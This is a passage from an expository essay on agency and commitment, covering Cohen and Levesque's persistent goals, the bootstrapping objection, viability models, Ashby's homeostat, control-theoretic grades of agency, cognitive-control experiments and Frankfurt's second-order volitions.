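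The condition for dropping a goal solves a puzzle that Drew McDermott posed. Dudley learns that Nell is tied to a railway line and plans to rescue her. Confident in his plan, he concludes that she will be safe. But someone who will be safe doesn't need rescuing, so he drops the plan. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, he has to keep the goal of rescuing her until he believes that she is safe now. A 1994 summary of the theory, *Cohen and Levesque*, lists seven properties of intention that they took from Bratman, including that agents try again when an attempt fails and that they need not intend every side effect they expect.

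Under a literal reading of the definition, the woman would keep working even if the university abolished the degree, because she could still finish the thesis. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention), Rao and Georgeff (1991) call such an agent fanatically committed. Cohen and Levesque also defined a relativised commitment, which an agent can drop when it stops believing in the reason for it.

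*Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, 2005) tries to repair faults that Munindar Singh found in Cohen and Levesque's logic. The logic requires an agent to believe that its persistent goal is not yet true, so an agent that has just done something cannot intend to do it again immediately. Cohen and Levesque also proved that, under certain conditions, an agent's persistent goals eventually come true. Singh objected that, according to this theorem, the goals would come true even if the agent never tried to achieve them. Creel adds an operator for expectation and redefines intention as commitment combined with expectation.

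The definition has a further problem as a theory of human commitment, because its condition for dropping a goal concerns what the agent will actually do. If the woman gives up in May out of boredom, still believing that she could finish, then she never had a persistent goal, and her decision in January was not a commitment. Nobody can break a commitment under this definition. Cohen and Levesque could accept that, because they wanted a specification for artificial agents. But people do break commitments, and a theory of human agency has to explain what they break.

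### Does deciding create a reason?

Suppose the woman does think it over in April, and her reasons for going out slightly outweigh her reasons for working, say by 10 to 9. If her earlier decision were another reason to work, with a weight of 2, working would now win by 11 to 10. She would have made working the right choice simply by deciding on it. This is the *bootstrapping objection* to the idea that intentions are reasons, and Bratman gave the classic statement of it in 1987. *One dogma of philosophy of action* (Smith, 2015) quotes Richard Holton's version, which is that merely forming an intention would then give someone a reason to act on it. Holton thinks this is plainly wrong.

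The standard examples against the view that decisions create reasons involve someone who has decided badly. In Bratman's, a person settles on one end out of weakness, though he firmly judges another to be better. It would be odd if this weakness gave him an extra reason to pursue the worse end. In John Broome's, you misjudge a close decision and intend to visit Paris when you shouldn't. If that intention gave you a reason to go, it would turn the mistake into the right choice. Smith replies that we shouldn't judge decisions in general by bad ones, just as we shouldn't judge how tubas sound by one that has fallen down the stairs. He claims only that the examples leave open whether good decisions create reasons, since bad ones may fail to do so because they are bad.

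That is fair, but it gives intentions only a small role. When someone has decided well, her intention and her other reasons favour the same action, so an extra reason would make a difference only if the options were tied or circumstances had changed since she decided. Brunero, in *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, notes that some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon and Ruth Chang, let intentions count only as tie-breakers, but argues that the objection applies to tie-breakers too.

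On Bratman's early view, a plan determines which options a person considers, rather than adding another reason for or against them. A habit of not reopening settled questions can be reasonable because it works well in general. This explains why someone who planned to stay at her desk can sensibly do so without thinking it over. It doesn't explain why staying would be sensible if she does think it over and the reasons still favour going out.

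In 2009 he went further and defended a limited form of bootstrapping. As Smith reports the argument, governing ourselves requires taking the means to the ends we intend. If we have a reason to govern ourselves, we therefore have a reason to be coherent in this way, apart from what the means will achieve. An intention can then give someone a reason to take the necessary steps. But coherence by itself doesn't favour keeping the plan, since the woman would be just as coherent if she dropped the thesis altogether.

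David Gauthier compared whole courses of action instead of single choices. In a case that goes back to Hume, two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart. The second farmer will help the first this week only if he can count on help next week, but by then the first will have nothing to gain by helping. A farmer who can commit himself to returning the help does better than one who can't. On Gauthier's view, which Mintoff discusses in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, it is rational to keep a commitment even when breaking it would be better from now on, as long as you expect your life to go better than it would have if you had made no commitment.

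### Staying on course

The woman's judgement in April may also be unreliable. Holton observes that temptation changes what people think best as well as what they want, so by eight o'clock she may sincerely believe that an evening off would help her work. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), he describes a *resolution* as an intention plus a second intention not to let contrary inclinations deflect the first. Someone is weak-willed if she revises a resolution too readily, even if she then does what she judges best. She can resist by reminding herself of what she decided, without reconsidering it.

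Millgram (2019), in *Bounded Agency*, treats this kind of resistance as the core of agency. He starts from Jenann Ismael's view that a self-governing system can see a course of action through while absorbing physical disturbances. A gust of wind or a group of children may stop a ball you kick across a car park towards your car, but if you walk, you lean into the wind and go round the children. A thermostat does something similar in a small way, but Millgram adds that an agent also absorbs reasons to stop, which a thermostat doesn't have. A friend of his decided to keep some time free of work, although every task on her list came with a convincing reason to do it. If she had yielded to them all, she would never have had any free time.

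Millgram prefers the word "mission" to "goal", since a politician may serve her voters for decades by repeatedly changing her goals and even her principles. He also argues that no single design for an agent is best everywhere. Citing Candace Vogler, he argues that planning works where other people also plan and the planner has enough reserves to absorb surprises. In a failed state, or in poverty so severe that every small expense upsets the schedule, someone who relies on plans will keep failing to carry them out. A person who does more of whatever is going well may manage better there, but she is more vulnerable to addictive drugs, which act directly on the feeling that things are going well.

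### Answering for a commitment

A program that retries a download until the file arrives, or until the server reports that the file doesn't exist, has something very like a persistent goal, but few people would say that it is committed to anything. Akeel Bilgrami argues in *Self-Knowledge and Resentment* (2006) that a commitment is more than a disposition to behave in a certain way. A committed person is also ready to criticise herself, and to accept criticism from others, when she fails to live up to it, and she tries to do better.

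This allows for broken commitments. If the woman goes out in April and thinks the next morning that she has let herself down, she was committed all along. If she doesn't mind, perhaps she only had a habit of working. By contrast, a failed download fails by the standard of whoever wanted the file.

Bilgrami agrees that committed people are disposed to criticize themselves, but he denies that the commitment consists in this disposition, because a person can always ask whether she ought to do what she is disposed to do. Even if he is wrong and a commitment is just a disposition, his criterion identifies a particular kind, which concerns how an agent treats its own failures.

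Christine Korsgaard makes a stronger claim, that people become agents by holding themselves to principles. Berdini (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism Reframed*, describes her central thesis as saying that the function of action is self-constitution. A person has many impulses, and if the strongest simply moved her, the action would happen in her but she would not be its author. By acting on principles, she unites her impulses and becomes an agent. Korsgaard compares these principles to a political constitution, which gives a state procedures for making decisions, so that it can do things a crowd can't, such as sign a treaty.

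Korsgaard's account closely parallels enactive theory. In both, a standard applies to something because of what it must do to be the thing it is. In enactive theory, a bacterium has to keep producing itself or it stops being a bacterium. In Korsgaard's account, an agent has to keep acting on principles or she becomes a collection of impulses.

The two theories also share a weakness. David Enoch asked why anyone should care about being an agent in Korsgaard's sense rather than a "shmagent", which is much like an agent but lacks the aim that supposedly makes someone an agent. The enactive account faced the same question about why a bacterium's success should matter. Korsgaard can reply that people have no alternative, since even deciding not to be an agent is an action. That shows the standard is inescapable, which is not quite the same as a reason to meet it.

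Berdini argues that Korsgaard's norms are neither necessary nor sufficient to account for the actions of people with what philosophers call disorders of agency. But she keeps Korsgaard's idea that being responsible means being answerable to others, which is close to Bilgrami's idea of readiness to accept criticism.

### A promise on the forager's line

Survival and commitments can both be expressed as limits on an agent's state. Suppose the forager has promised to visit position 1 at least once every ten steps. Its state must now include the number of steps since its last visit. Let K be the region in which the forager is alive and C the region in which that number is at most ten. To survive and keep its promise, the forager must stay in both K and C.

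The forager can do so from any of the nine safe states if the count starts at zero. It steps from the food to position 1, arrives with 3 units of energy, and returns with 2, which the food restores to 4. The promise also gives it a basis for choosing between equally safe policies. Of the 48 safe policies, 24 keep the promise, and the other 24 break it because the forager stays at the food once it gets there.

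Now suppose the promise is to visit position 2. A forager that leaves the food with 4 units arrives with 2, has 1 left when it is back at position 1, and runs out as it reaches the food. It can arrive but not return. If it starts at the food, it can wait there for eight steps without breaking its promise, but then it must either set out and die or stay and break its word. In terms of kernels,

Viab(K ∩ C) ⊆ Viab(K) ∩ Viab(C),

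where K ∩ C contains the states that are in both regions and ⊆ means "is contained in". If the forager can meet both limits together for ever, it can certainly meet each one separately, but the reverse doesn't hold. Here it can survive for ever from nine states, and it could keep the promise for ever from any of them if death did not stop it, yet there is no state from which it can do both.

Whether a promise conflicts with survival depends on the agent's resources as well as the promise. If the forager could store 5 units, it would get back from position 2 with 1 to spare. If any step might use 2 units instead of 1, even position 1 would no longer be safe in the worst case, since the forager might arrive with 2 units and use both getting home. This illustrates Vogler's point that planning requires reserves.

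If only one step in a hundred uses 2 units, a round trip to position 1 is fatal only when both steps do, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The forager would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 trips. Many real conflicts between commitment and survival involve small, repeated risks like this. Someone who drives across the country every month to see her father accepts a small risk of dying each time, and nobody thinks this makes her less of an agent.

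### The hunger striker and the parent

People sometimes keep a promise that they expect to kill them. In 1981 Bobby Sands, a member of the Irish Republican Army, refused food in a prison in Northern Ireland for 66 days to demand that the British government treat him and his fellow inmates as political prisoners. He and nine others who joined the strike died. A hunger strike seems to require control, because the striker has to resist the body's pressure to eat, day after day. Strikers also use what they know about their own limits to influence how long the strike will last, since taking water and salt keeps them alive longer.

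Theories that define agency by survival have trouble with a person like Sands. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure would assign negative value to what he knew about the dispute because, like the mutant bacterium that swims away from food, he would have lived longer without that knowledge. Solé and colleagues' formula would give him a high score because his survival depended heavily on what he did. But it could give the same score to a prisoner who was doing everything he could to get food.

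Under the 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, the changes an agent makes in an interaction must help to maintain some of its own processes. Refusing food does the opposite for Sands's metabolism. A defender might reasonably drop this requirement and say that only the capacity to act has to come from self-maintenance. People can then use that capacity for other purposes, just as a bird can shade its nest with wings that evolved for flying.

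Gauthier's view doesn't fully justify the strike either. It may be rational to commit to starving if the authorities are likely to give in before you die. Once it is clear that they won't, continuing makes your life go worse than if you had never begun, so by Gauthier's condition you should stop. Strikers who continue at that point may be mistaken, but they are still agents, acting on a commitment they could drop at any time.

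A parent who pushes her child out of the path of a lorry and is killed may have no plan. Natural selection helps to explain why parents protect their children, though it does less well with adoptive parents, and it wasn't this parent's reason for acting. Another option is to count the child as part of the agent. *I Act Therefore I Live* (Tomczyk, 2024) discusses Fred Cummins's suggestion that a cat and the kitten she is warming could count as one system. If parent and child are one system too, the parent's death is like a lizard's loss of its tail. But then the whole system performed the rescue, and the child took part in sacrificing its own parent, which is plainly false.

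An enactive theorist can also look for norms outside the individual. Pescador Canales and Mojica (2022), in *Making us Autonomous*, argue that moral norms arise mainly between people, because people can irrevocably harm or expand one another's autonomy. This explains why the parent has a moral obligation to the child. It also means that some of an agent's norms don't come from what it needs to keep itself going.

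### Habits and identities that need upkeep

Enactive theorists can reply that a person has to maintain more than a body. *Sensorimotor autonomy* is the self-maintenance of patterns of sensing and moving. A violinist's habits of tuning, bowing and listening sustain one another, and all would fade if she stopped playing. Egbert's robot had simple versions of such habits. In *Sensorimotor Life* (2017), Ezequiel Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Xabier Barandiaran describe a network of interdependent habits, in which an act is good or bad depending on how it affects the network. Tomczyk notes that enactive theorists usually assume a living body here but explain the agent's autonomy by how its interaction with its surroundings is organised.

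A person's identity may be precarious in the same way. A prisoner on hunger strike who thinks of himself as a soldier in a cause keeps that identity partly by refusing the food his jailers offer. If he eats, his body recovers, but he may no longer be able to see himself as a soldier. Korsgaard similarly held in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that someone who betrays the identity that makes her life worth living is, for practical purposes, as good as dead. On this view, the survival of the hunger striker's body conflicts with the survival of his identity.

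This explains why giving in can feel like losing oneself. But the identity depends on the body, so Sands's death ended both. If the norm were to keep the identity going for as long as possible, a hunger strike that always stopped just short of death would be better than one that ended in death. The reply also mistakes the parent's aim, which is for her child to live. We would think less of her if her aim were to go on being a good parent.

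A smoking habit maintains itself too, and a smoker may wish it didn't, so self-maintenance can't determine which of these patterns a person endorses. Bilgrami's criterion identifies these better, because a smoker who wants to stop will criticise herself for lighting a cigarette and not for putting it out.

### Levels, or two notions of agency

Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, places human action at the end of a long series that begins with chemistry. His simplest case is a protocell, a forerunner of the living cell, which runs on three reactions:

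A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food, W is waste and M is the material of the membrane. Each turn of the cycle uses up one A and makes two. The membrane decays, so B has to produce M fast enough to replace what is lost. The membrane also has to let F in quickly enough to feed the cycle but slowly enough not to burst. Each component can therefore do its part well or badly, and for Barandiaran, norms originate in this difference.

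He adds that protocells, bacteria and plants are far from having genuine intentions. Human agency also depends on other kinds of organisation, in the brain and in society, which are nested in one another and in the body. He says we need the concepts of norms, intentions and reasons to describe purposeful systems, from protocells to people.

One could develop this by treating norms, intentions and reasons as levels. Each level could not exist without the ones below it, but would not have to take its aims from them. Sands, for example, needed a working body to protest, but the protest did not have to be for the sake of his body. Barandiaran does not work this out, and leaves a detailed account of human autonomy for elsewhere. A theory of levels would still have to explain how a reason can overrule the body's norms, and why this is an exercise of agency while the mutant bacterium's swimming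 away from food is a defect.

It may be simpler to accept that "agency" has two meanings. Tomczyk contrasts Davidson's notion, which requires beliefs, intentions and a language to express them in, with the enactive one, which requires none of these. She also separates the organism from the person. Much of what happens in a human body helps the organism survive, but writing a book or voting does not do so directly, and she thinks such activities are more accurately attributed to the person. By that distinction, the hunger striker is succeeding as a person even though the organism is failing.

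This reply is the most convincing because it doesn't have to present the strike as a hidden form of survival. Its drawback is that evidence of agency in one sense is no longer evidence of agency in the other. *E. coli* regulates its own survival but has no commitments to break, while a person can keep a commitment even when doing so kills her.

The two notions still can't be entirely separate when they apply to the same human being. The striker's hunger is his own, and he has only one body with which to meet both standards. Similarly, the forager's promise and its need for food are separate limits with separate sources, but they conflict at position 2 because the forager has to meet both with the same 4 units of energy.

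## Meta-control: adjusting how one controls

*Meta-control* is the regulation of the control process itself. It determines which goal a system pursues, which strategy it uses, how firmly it holds the goal, and when it reconsiders. For example, a woman whose plan starts to damage her health exercises meta-control by keeping to the plan, looking for an easier way to carry it out, or giving it up. Both viability and commitment accounts of agency must include meta-control, because an organism dies if it keeps to a policy that no longer feeds it, and plans are of little use to someone who reconsiders them every evening or never does.

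Meta-control always has a target, which is the part of the control process that changes, and an objective, which is the result the change should bring about. Someone who turns a thermostat down from 20 °C to 17 °C to save money changes the reference value. If she instead makes the heater come on at 19 °C and go off at 21 °C to reduce wear on the switch, she changes the policy. In both examples, a person does the meta-control and the thermostat does the control. It is harder to explain how one system can do both.

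### Ashby's second loop

In *Design for a Brain* (1952), Ashby describes a student learning to use a microscope. To centre an object that appears on the right, she has to push the slide further right, because the microscope reverses the image. At first her ordinary reactions move the object the wrong way, but within a few days she learns to move it correctly. Ashby takes her early mistakes as evidence that the nervous system has no inborn mechanism for handling this reversal.

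The microscope has turned negative feedback into positive feedback. Let x be the deviation from the centre and k a setting in the controller, and let e be 1 in ordinary surroundings and −1 in reversed ones:

x(t+1) = (1 + e · k) · x(t).

With k = −0.5, the deviation halves at every step in ordinary surroundings. In reversed surroundings it grows by half at every step, so a deviation of 1 passes 10 on the sixth step. Reacting faster or more often by the same rule would make the deviation grow faster, so k has to change.

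Ashby's solution was *ultrastability*, in which a second, slower feedback loop changes the controller when essential variables leave their limits. Suppose that whenever the deviation x is above 10, a slow mechanism picks k at random from −0.5 and 0.5. Sooner or later it picks 0.5, x shrinks below 10, and the picking stops, without the mechanism ever identifying the fault.

Di Paolo's (2006) lectures describe the two loops. The first connects the organism's senses and movements with its surroundings. The second runs from the surroundings through the essential variables to the parameters that govern the first loop. If the whole system then finds a new equilibrium, it has adapted. Ashby's parameters are *step-functions*, which stay constant for a time and then jump, but Di Paolo notes that other systems may change theirs in other ways.

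Ashby built a machine in the 1940s to demonstrate the principle. His *homeostat* had four units, each with a pivoting magnet whose position determined the current that the unit sent to the others. Each unit also had a rotary switch with 25 randomly chosen settings, which determined how the incoming currents acted on its magnet. When a magnet swung too far from the centre, a relay moved that unit's switch to the next setting, and kept moving it at intervals until the magnet came back. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat*, the machine came to rest only when its behaviour kept the critical variable within the desired limits.

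Four switches with 25 positions each allow 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Many of them make the magnets swing to their stops, but the machine only had to reach one that didn't. When Ashby reversed a connection by hand, as the microscope does, the magnets settled again after some swinging and switching. They also settled after he tied two of them together so that they had to move as one, although he had not designed the machine for that.

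Ashby compared this to natural selection. Instability triggers a change of settings, while stable settings remain, much as organisms that die early leave no offspring. This explains well how something can adapt without understanding its situation. But a single organism has to survive its own experiments, whereas natural selection can continue after individual failures because there are many organisms.

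The forager may have little time to change its policy. Suppose it starts at position 1 with 4 units of energy and its policy is to walk away from the food. If a second loop changes the policy when energy falls to 2, the forager is already at position 3, too far away to get back. If the loop acts at 3 units, the forager is at position 2 and can still get back, but only if the first new policy it tries is right. An ultrastable organism therefore needs its second loop to act well before the limit of survival, while the organism is still in its viability kernel and has time for some wrong guesses. The homeostat did not have this problem, because it was not harmed when a magnet hit its stop.

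### Adapting part by part

Random search also becomes hopeless as a system grows. Ashby explained this with a row of wheels that can each stop at A or B. The search succeeds when every wheel shows A. Suppose there are 1,000 wheels, each with an even chance of showing A, and one spin per second.

- Someone who spins all the wheels together, and starts again whenever any of them shows B, needs about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds on average, or 3 × 10²⁹³ years.
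- Someone who spins one wheel until it shows A and then moves on to the next needs about 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes.
- Someone who spins all the wheels, leaves the ones that show A, and spins only the rest again needs about 11 seconds.

A system can adapt much faster if it keeps partial successes. Ashby concluded that the brain must be able to adapt in parts, because a brain that had to get everything right at once would never adapt. He proposed that many of its variables are *part-functions*, which stay constant for some periods and vary in others. While the variables between two parts are constant, a change in one part doesn't disturb the other.

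An organism can adapt part by part only to the extent that its problems can be divided into nearly independent ones. Ashby's example of an engine driver shows why the right action for one part often depends on the others. Bending his elbow closes the throttle when he stands on one side of the cab and opens it when he stands on the other, so the right elbow movement depends on where he is standing. In *Ashby’s mobile homeostat*, Battle used a simulated homeostat to control a robot that had to adapt to its surroundings, and the time it needed to adapt increased with the number of units.

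Partial plans similarly save effort, because they keep what is already settled. If every new difficulty made the thesis writer reconsider her career, topic and chapter together, it would be like spinning all the wheels again.

### What a system may change while it runs

Ashby's second loop changes settings, but engineers now build controllers that can change much more. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) propose grading agency by what a system has the authority to change while running. They call a system autonomous if it operates without outside intervention, even if its control law never changes, and say it has agency if it can alter how it turns information into action.

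| Level | What the system can change as it runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | An ordinary thermostat |
| 2 | Its memory and the controller's parameters | A thermostat that learns how fast the house cools |
| 3 | Which controller or tool it uses, from a fixed set | A vehicle that calls a route planner when it expects to drift off course |
| 4 | How its components are connected | A robot that adds a step to estimate its position before it plans |
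| 5 | Its objective and the design of its controller | A system that revises its own task |

The homeostat fits best at Level 3 because its switches select from ready-made settings. The woman with a thesis is at Level 5 because she can give up her goal. A device that picks a new set temperature at random every morning seems to be at Level 5 too. The grading therefore measures how much a system can change, not whether it makes those changes well or for reasons of its own. It also doesn't measure restraint in making them, some of which a commitment requires.

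Eslami and Yu show why a controller needs restraint too. They use a *Lyapunov function*, a number V that is zero when the system is at its target and larger the further away it is. With everything else held constant, V shrinks at a rate of at least γ. Every change the system makes to itself uses up some of that rate. Their theorem guarantees that the system settles if

γ > L₁ρ + L₂η + βτ + ln(ν₁)/T₁ + ln(ν₂)/T₂.

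The first term on the right accounts for adapting parameters, where ρ is the highest speed of adaptation and L₁ measures how strongly adaptation affects V. The second likewise accounts for revising the objective. The third accounts for delay, where τ is the total time spent sensing, reasoning and waiting for tools. The last two terms cover sudden changes. Switching controllers can multiply V by up to ν₁ and happens on average once every T₁ seconds. Rearranging the components can multiply V by up to ν₂ and happens on average once every T₂ seconds. For example, if V is multiplied by 2.2 every four seconds, its average growth rate is ln(2.2)/4 = 0.197 per second.

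Adaptation, switching and reasoning all use up the same γ, so a system that adapts faster must switch less often, and one that reasons for longer must adapt more slowly and switch less often. In a system of several agents, each may control only one of these terms, and then none can check the total.

In their simulation, γ is 0.609. In one run, adaptation uses up 0.120 of this, delay 0.075 and switching 0.197, which leaves a margin of 0.217, and the system settles. In the other, the three values are 2.8, 0.5 and 1.971, and the system goes out of control. The second run is weak evidence for a shared margin, because adaptation and switching each exceed 0.609 on their own. A better test would use values such as 0.3, 0.2 and 0.197, which are each below 0.609 but add up to 0.697. In a separate simulation that comes closer to this test, the system needed longer intervals between switches to remain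 stable as Eslami and Yu increased the delay.

The condition is conservative. It is sufficient but not necessary, so a system that exceeds its margin may still be stable. When the condition holds, the system's state, its parameters and the continuously changing parts of its design all converge to fixed values. The theorem therefore covers systems that eventually stop revising themselves, which limits its application to agency, since a person may take up one project after another for the rest of her life.

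Eslami and Yu point out that a system that always chooses the controller that looks best at the moment can become unstable by switching too often. Their remedy is *hysteresis*, like the thermostat's gap between 19 °C and 21 °C. Suppose a score compares two controllers, and the system switches to the first only when the score rises above h and to the second only when it falls below −h. If the score changes by at most M per second, at least 2h/M seconds must pass between switches, which is ten seconds when h = 0.5 and M = 0.1.

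This resembles a commitment, and it supports Bratman's case for stable plans without mentioning reasons or rationality. But hysteresis responds only to the size of an advantage. The woman would drop her plan at once for some small pieces of news, such as a letter saying that the university had already awarded her the degree, but she would keep it despite a very strong wish to go out.

### Holding a goal and noticing a fire

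Psychologists ask how people set such a balance. Thomas Goschke calls the problems involved *control dilemmas*, because meeting one demand on control makes it harder to meet another. People have to hold a goal against distractions but be ready to change it, and concentrate on a task but still notice danger. They also have to choose between options that have worked and ones that might work better, and between long-term goals and present desires. Bernhard Hommel's theory of *metacontrol* addresses similar problems with a single scale from persistence to flexibility. In a persistent state, the current goal strongly influences what a person attends to, and alternatives compete strongly, so one of them wins clearly. In a flexible state, the goal has less influence and the alternatives compete less strongly.

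Dreisbach and Goschke's *How Positive Affect Modulates Cognitive Control* (2004) tested whether brief pleasant experiences shift the balance. Participants saw two letters or two digits in different colours and classified the one in the target colour, for example as a vowel or a consonant. After 40 trials the target colour changed in one of two ways, and 20 more trials followed.

- In the *perseveration* condition, the new target had a colour that participants had not seen before, and the distractor had the old target colour. Anyone still attending to the old colour would respond more slowly.
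- In the *learned irrelevance* condition, the target had the old distractor colour, and the distractor had a new one. Anyone drawn to new things would respond more slowly.

In the main experiment, 32 students saw a picture for a quarter of a second before each trial, pleasant for half of them and neutral for the others. Dreisbach and Goschke compared reaction times on the five trials before and after the change. When the target and distractor called for different keys, students who saw neutral pictures slowed down in the perseveration condition, while those who saw pleasant ones showed no reliable slowing. In the learned irrelevance condition, the pleasant-picture group slowed down more than the neutral-picture group. An interaction this large (F(1, 30) = 11.34) would occur less than one time in a hundred if the pictures made no difference.

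Pleasant pictures are also more arousing than neutral ones. Dreisbach and Goschke therefore showed 17 other students unpleasant pictures, which earlier viewers had rated slightly more arousing than the pleasant ones. The results resembled those for neutral pictures, so arousal alone probably doesn't explain the effect.

The opposite effects in the two conditions rule out a general improvement or impairment. But the groups were small, and each student contributed at most 15 trials after a change in each condition. In *The volatile nature of positive affect effects*, Hefer and Dreisbach (2018) acknowledge inconsistent findings on a related effect, that positive feelings make people prepare less for what is coming. The students' ratings of their own mood also did not change during the experiment. If the result is right, a picture can adjust how firmly someone holds a goal without her choosing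 this, and probably without her noticing.

A second study, *Conflict-Triggered Goal Shielding* (2008), looked at what people miss while they concentrate. Goschke and Dreisbach asked 40 students to respond to arrows that appeared above, below, left or right of a central point. Half the students reported which way the arrow pointed, and the other half reported where it was. All of them also had to press the space bar when a rare cue appeared. The cue was any arrow at the bottom in some blocks and any arrow pointing down in others. Each student did six blocks of 204 trials, with six cues in each block.

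Three of the six cues were arrows at the bottom pointing down, so position and direction agreed. In the other three they conflicted, as when a downward arrow appeared at the top. Students missed the cue more often when the two conflicted (F(1, 38) = 18.19). The difference was larger when the cue depended on the feature they were supposed to ignore, such as position for students reporting direction (F(1, 38) = 6.21).

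Goschke and Dreisbach infer that conflict makes people protect the current goal by suppressing what is irrelevant to it. If conflict merely made the task harder, it should have impaired detection of both kinds of cue equally. This suppression can be dangerous, as in their example of someone who fails to notice the smell of fire while preparing a talk. Similarly, the effort that keeps the woman at her desk from thinking about the warm evening may also keep her from noticing that her argument has gone wrong.

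### A model of the trade-off

Sebastian Musslick and his colleagues built a neural-network model in which this trade-off is unavoidable. Each of two tasks has a control unit that excites itself and inhibits the other, and a parameter called *gain* determines how sharply the units respond to their input. High gain makes the active task dominate, which reduces distraction but slows switching to the other task. *Stability and flexibility in cognitive control* describes such states as basins in a landscape. A deeper basin makes it harder for a distraction to dislodge the system, but a deliberate switch also takes more effort.

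A simplified version has a single variable x, which is near 1 when task A is in control and near −1 when task B is:

x(t+1) = tanh( g · (x(t) + I) ).

The function tanh keeps x between −1 and 1, g is the gain, and I is the outside influence, which is negative if it favours B. Suppose A is in control, a steady distraction has I = −0.2, and a genuine signal to change to B has I = −0.4.

| Gain | Distraction of −0.2 | Signal of −0.4 |
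|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Loses task A | Changes to B in 3 steps |
| 2 | Keeps task A | Changes to B in 5 steps |
| 3 | Keeps task A | Never changes |

A gain of 2 works best here, but it takes two more steps than a gain of 1.5. If some distractions were as strong as the signal, no gain would separate them. The best setting also depends on how often tasks change, and Musslick and his colleagues argued that people who have to switch often should therefore use a lower gain. On this view, the apparent weakness of human concentration may be a reasonable setting for people who are often interrupted.

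It is less certain that people trade stability against flexibility along a single dimension. *Control dilemma: Evidence of the stability–flexibility trade-off* supports that view. Its single-parameter model explained the results better than rival models, and more distractors made people more stable and less flexible. Geddert, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling of control over task switching and cross-task interference*, reached a different conclusion from two task-switching data sets. Both of their two-dimensional models reproduced the main patterns, but neither of their one-dimensional models did. The model that predicted best treats stability and flexibility as distinct but allows them to trade off in some people and situations.

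In the simplified model, the second dimension could be the ability to tell signals from distractions. Someone who could weaken a distraction from −0.2 to −0.1 and leave a signal of −0.4 unchanged could use a gain of 1.5, stay on her task when distracted and still switch in three steps when signalled. This would make her more stable and more flexible. People can also learn when to be flexible. *Balancing Cognitive Flexibility and Stability* describes an experiment in which Senne Braem rewarded people more for switching tasks than for repeating them. These people later switched more often when they were free to choose.

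### When to think again

Plans raise the same problem on a longer timescale. An agent has to decide when to reconsider its plan, and reconsidering takes time that it could spend carrying the plan out. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette studied this problem with the Tileworld, a simulated grid on which a robot scores points by filling holes that appear and disappear. They suggested in *Introducing the Tileworld* that the best way to decide when to deliberate depends largely on the environment.

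*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compared agents that reconsidered their plans more or less often in a simplified Tileworld. A *bold* agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, and a *cautious* one reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time confirming plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents could do better, because they noticed sooner that their target hole had disappeared or a better one had appeared.

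For example, suppose a hole is ten steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes two. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 12 units. The cautious agent plans before every step and arrives after 30, so it gets nothing if the hole lasts only 20. But if the hole disappears just after the agents set out, the cautious agent finds out the next time it plans, while the bold agent walks all the way to an empty square.

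Kinny and Georgeff also studied agents that reconsidered when particular events occurred, such as when the hole they were heading for disappeared. This is closer to how people treat plans. The woman reviews her thesis when her supervisor leaves or her data turn out to be wrong, rather than every ten days.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a more general rule at about the same time, treating thinking as an action with its own benefits and drawbacks. The *value of a computation* is the expected worth of what the agent would do after it, minus the expected worth of what the agent would do now, minus whatever the agent loses by computing. Thinking that cannot change what the agent does is therefore never worth doing.

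Suppose that reconsidering a plan lowers the agent's utility by 1 and has a probability p of finding a plan that is better by 4. The expected net gain is 4p − 1, so reconsidering is worthwhile when p is above 0.25. At p = 0.2 the expected net gain is −0.2, so the agent should keep its plan despite a one-in-five chance of finding a better one.

Estimating p for the rule also takes effort. If the effort of working out that p is 0.3 amounts to 0.3, it exceeds the 0.2 the agent stood to gain. Russell and Wefald therefore used shortcuts, such as assuming that each computation would be the last before the agent acts. This assumption can fail badly. For example, two checks might each take 1 unit of effort and be useless separately, but together have an even chance of revealing a plan that is better by 8. Running both has a net value of 4 − 2 = 2, but an agent that evaluates one check at a time runs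 neither.

The value of thinking also depends on how well one thinks. Holton argued that temptation distorts judgement, so reconsidering at eight o'clock on a warm evening may be harmful even if it takes no effort. Suppose reconsidering has a 5 per cent chance of finding a plan that is better by 4, and a 50 per cent chance of persuading the woman to go out by mistake, leaving her worse off by 2. The expected value of reconsidering is then 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and she would do better to wait until the next morning. A resolution is partly a way of deciding in advance when to trust one's judgement.

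### Wanting to want

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Frankfurt argued that people care what kind of agent they are, which an agent can follow Russell and Wefald's rule without doing. He distinguished *first-order desires* to do something, such as take a drug, from *second-order desires*, which are about one's own desires. He was most interested in the *second-order volition*, in which someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act.

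A second-order desire isn't always a second-order volition. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving so he can understand them better. He wants to desire the drug, but he doesn't want that desire to make him take it.

Frankfurt contrasted two addicts who both crave a drug and also want not to take it. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire not to take it, and feels defeated by his craving when he takes the drug anyway. Frankfurt called this kind of preference about which desire to act on a second-order volition. The other addict, whom he called a *wanton*, has no such preference, though he may reason well about how to get the drug. Frankfurt thought that only beings with second-order volitions are persons, and that all nonhuman animals, young children and possibly some adults are wantons.

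The word "meta-control" can cover both adjusting how one pursues an aim and having a view about which aims should move one. The homeostat changes its own settings but has no preference among them, and the students in Dreisbach and Goschke's experiment did not choose how the pictures affected their concentration. A wanton could have a great deal of the first kind of meta-control while having no view about which aims should move him. He might switch strategies skilfully and reconsider his plans at the right moments. He might even have what Fleig-Goldstein calls *meta-reflection*, the capacity to keep pursuing an aim as well as resources allow by changing strategy when one's internal limits change.

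Second-order volitions also describe the hunger striker better than the goal of survival does. He wants to eat but doesn't want to act on that desire, and by his own standard he succeeds as long as he doesn't. The unwilling addict also has a desire he doesn't want to act on, but he fails to resist it.

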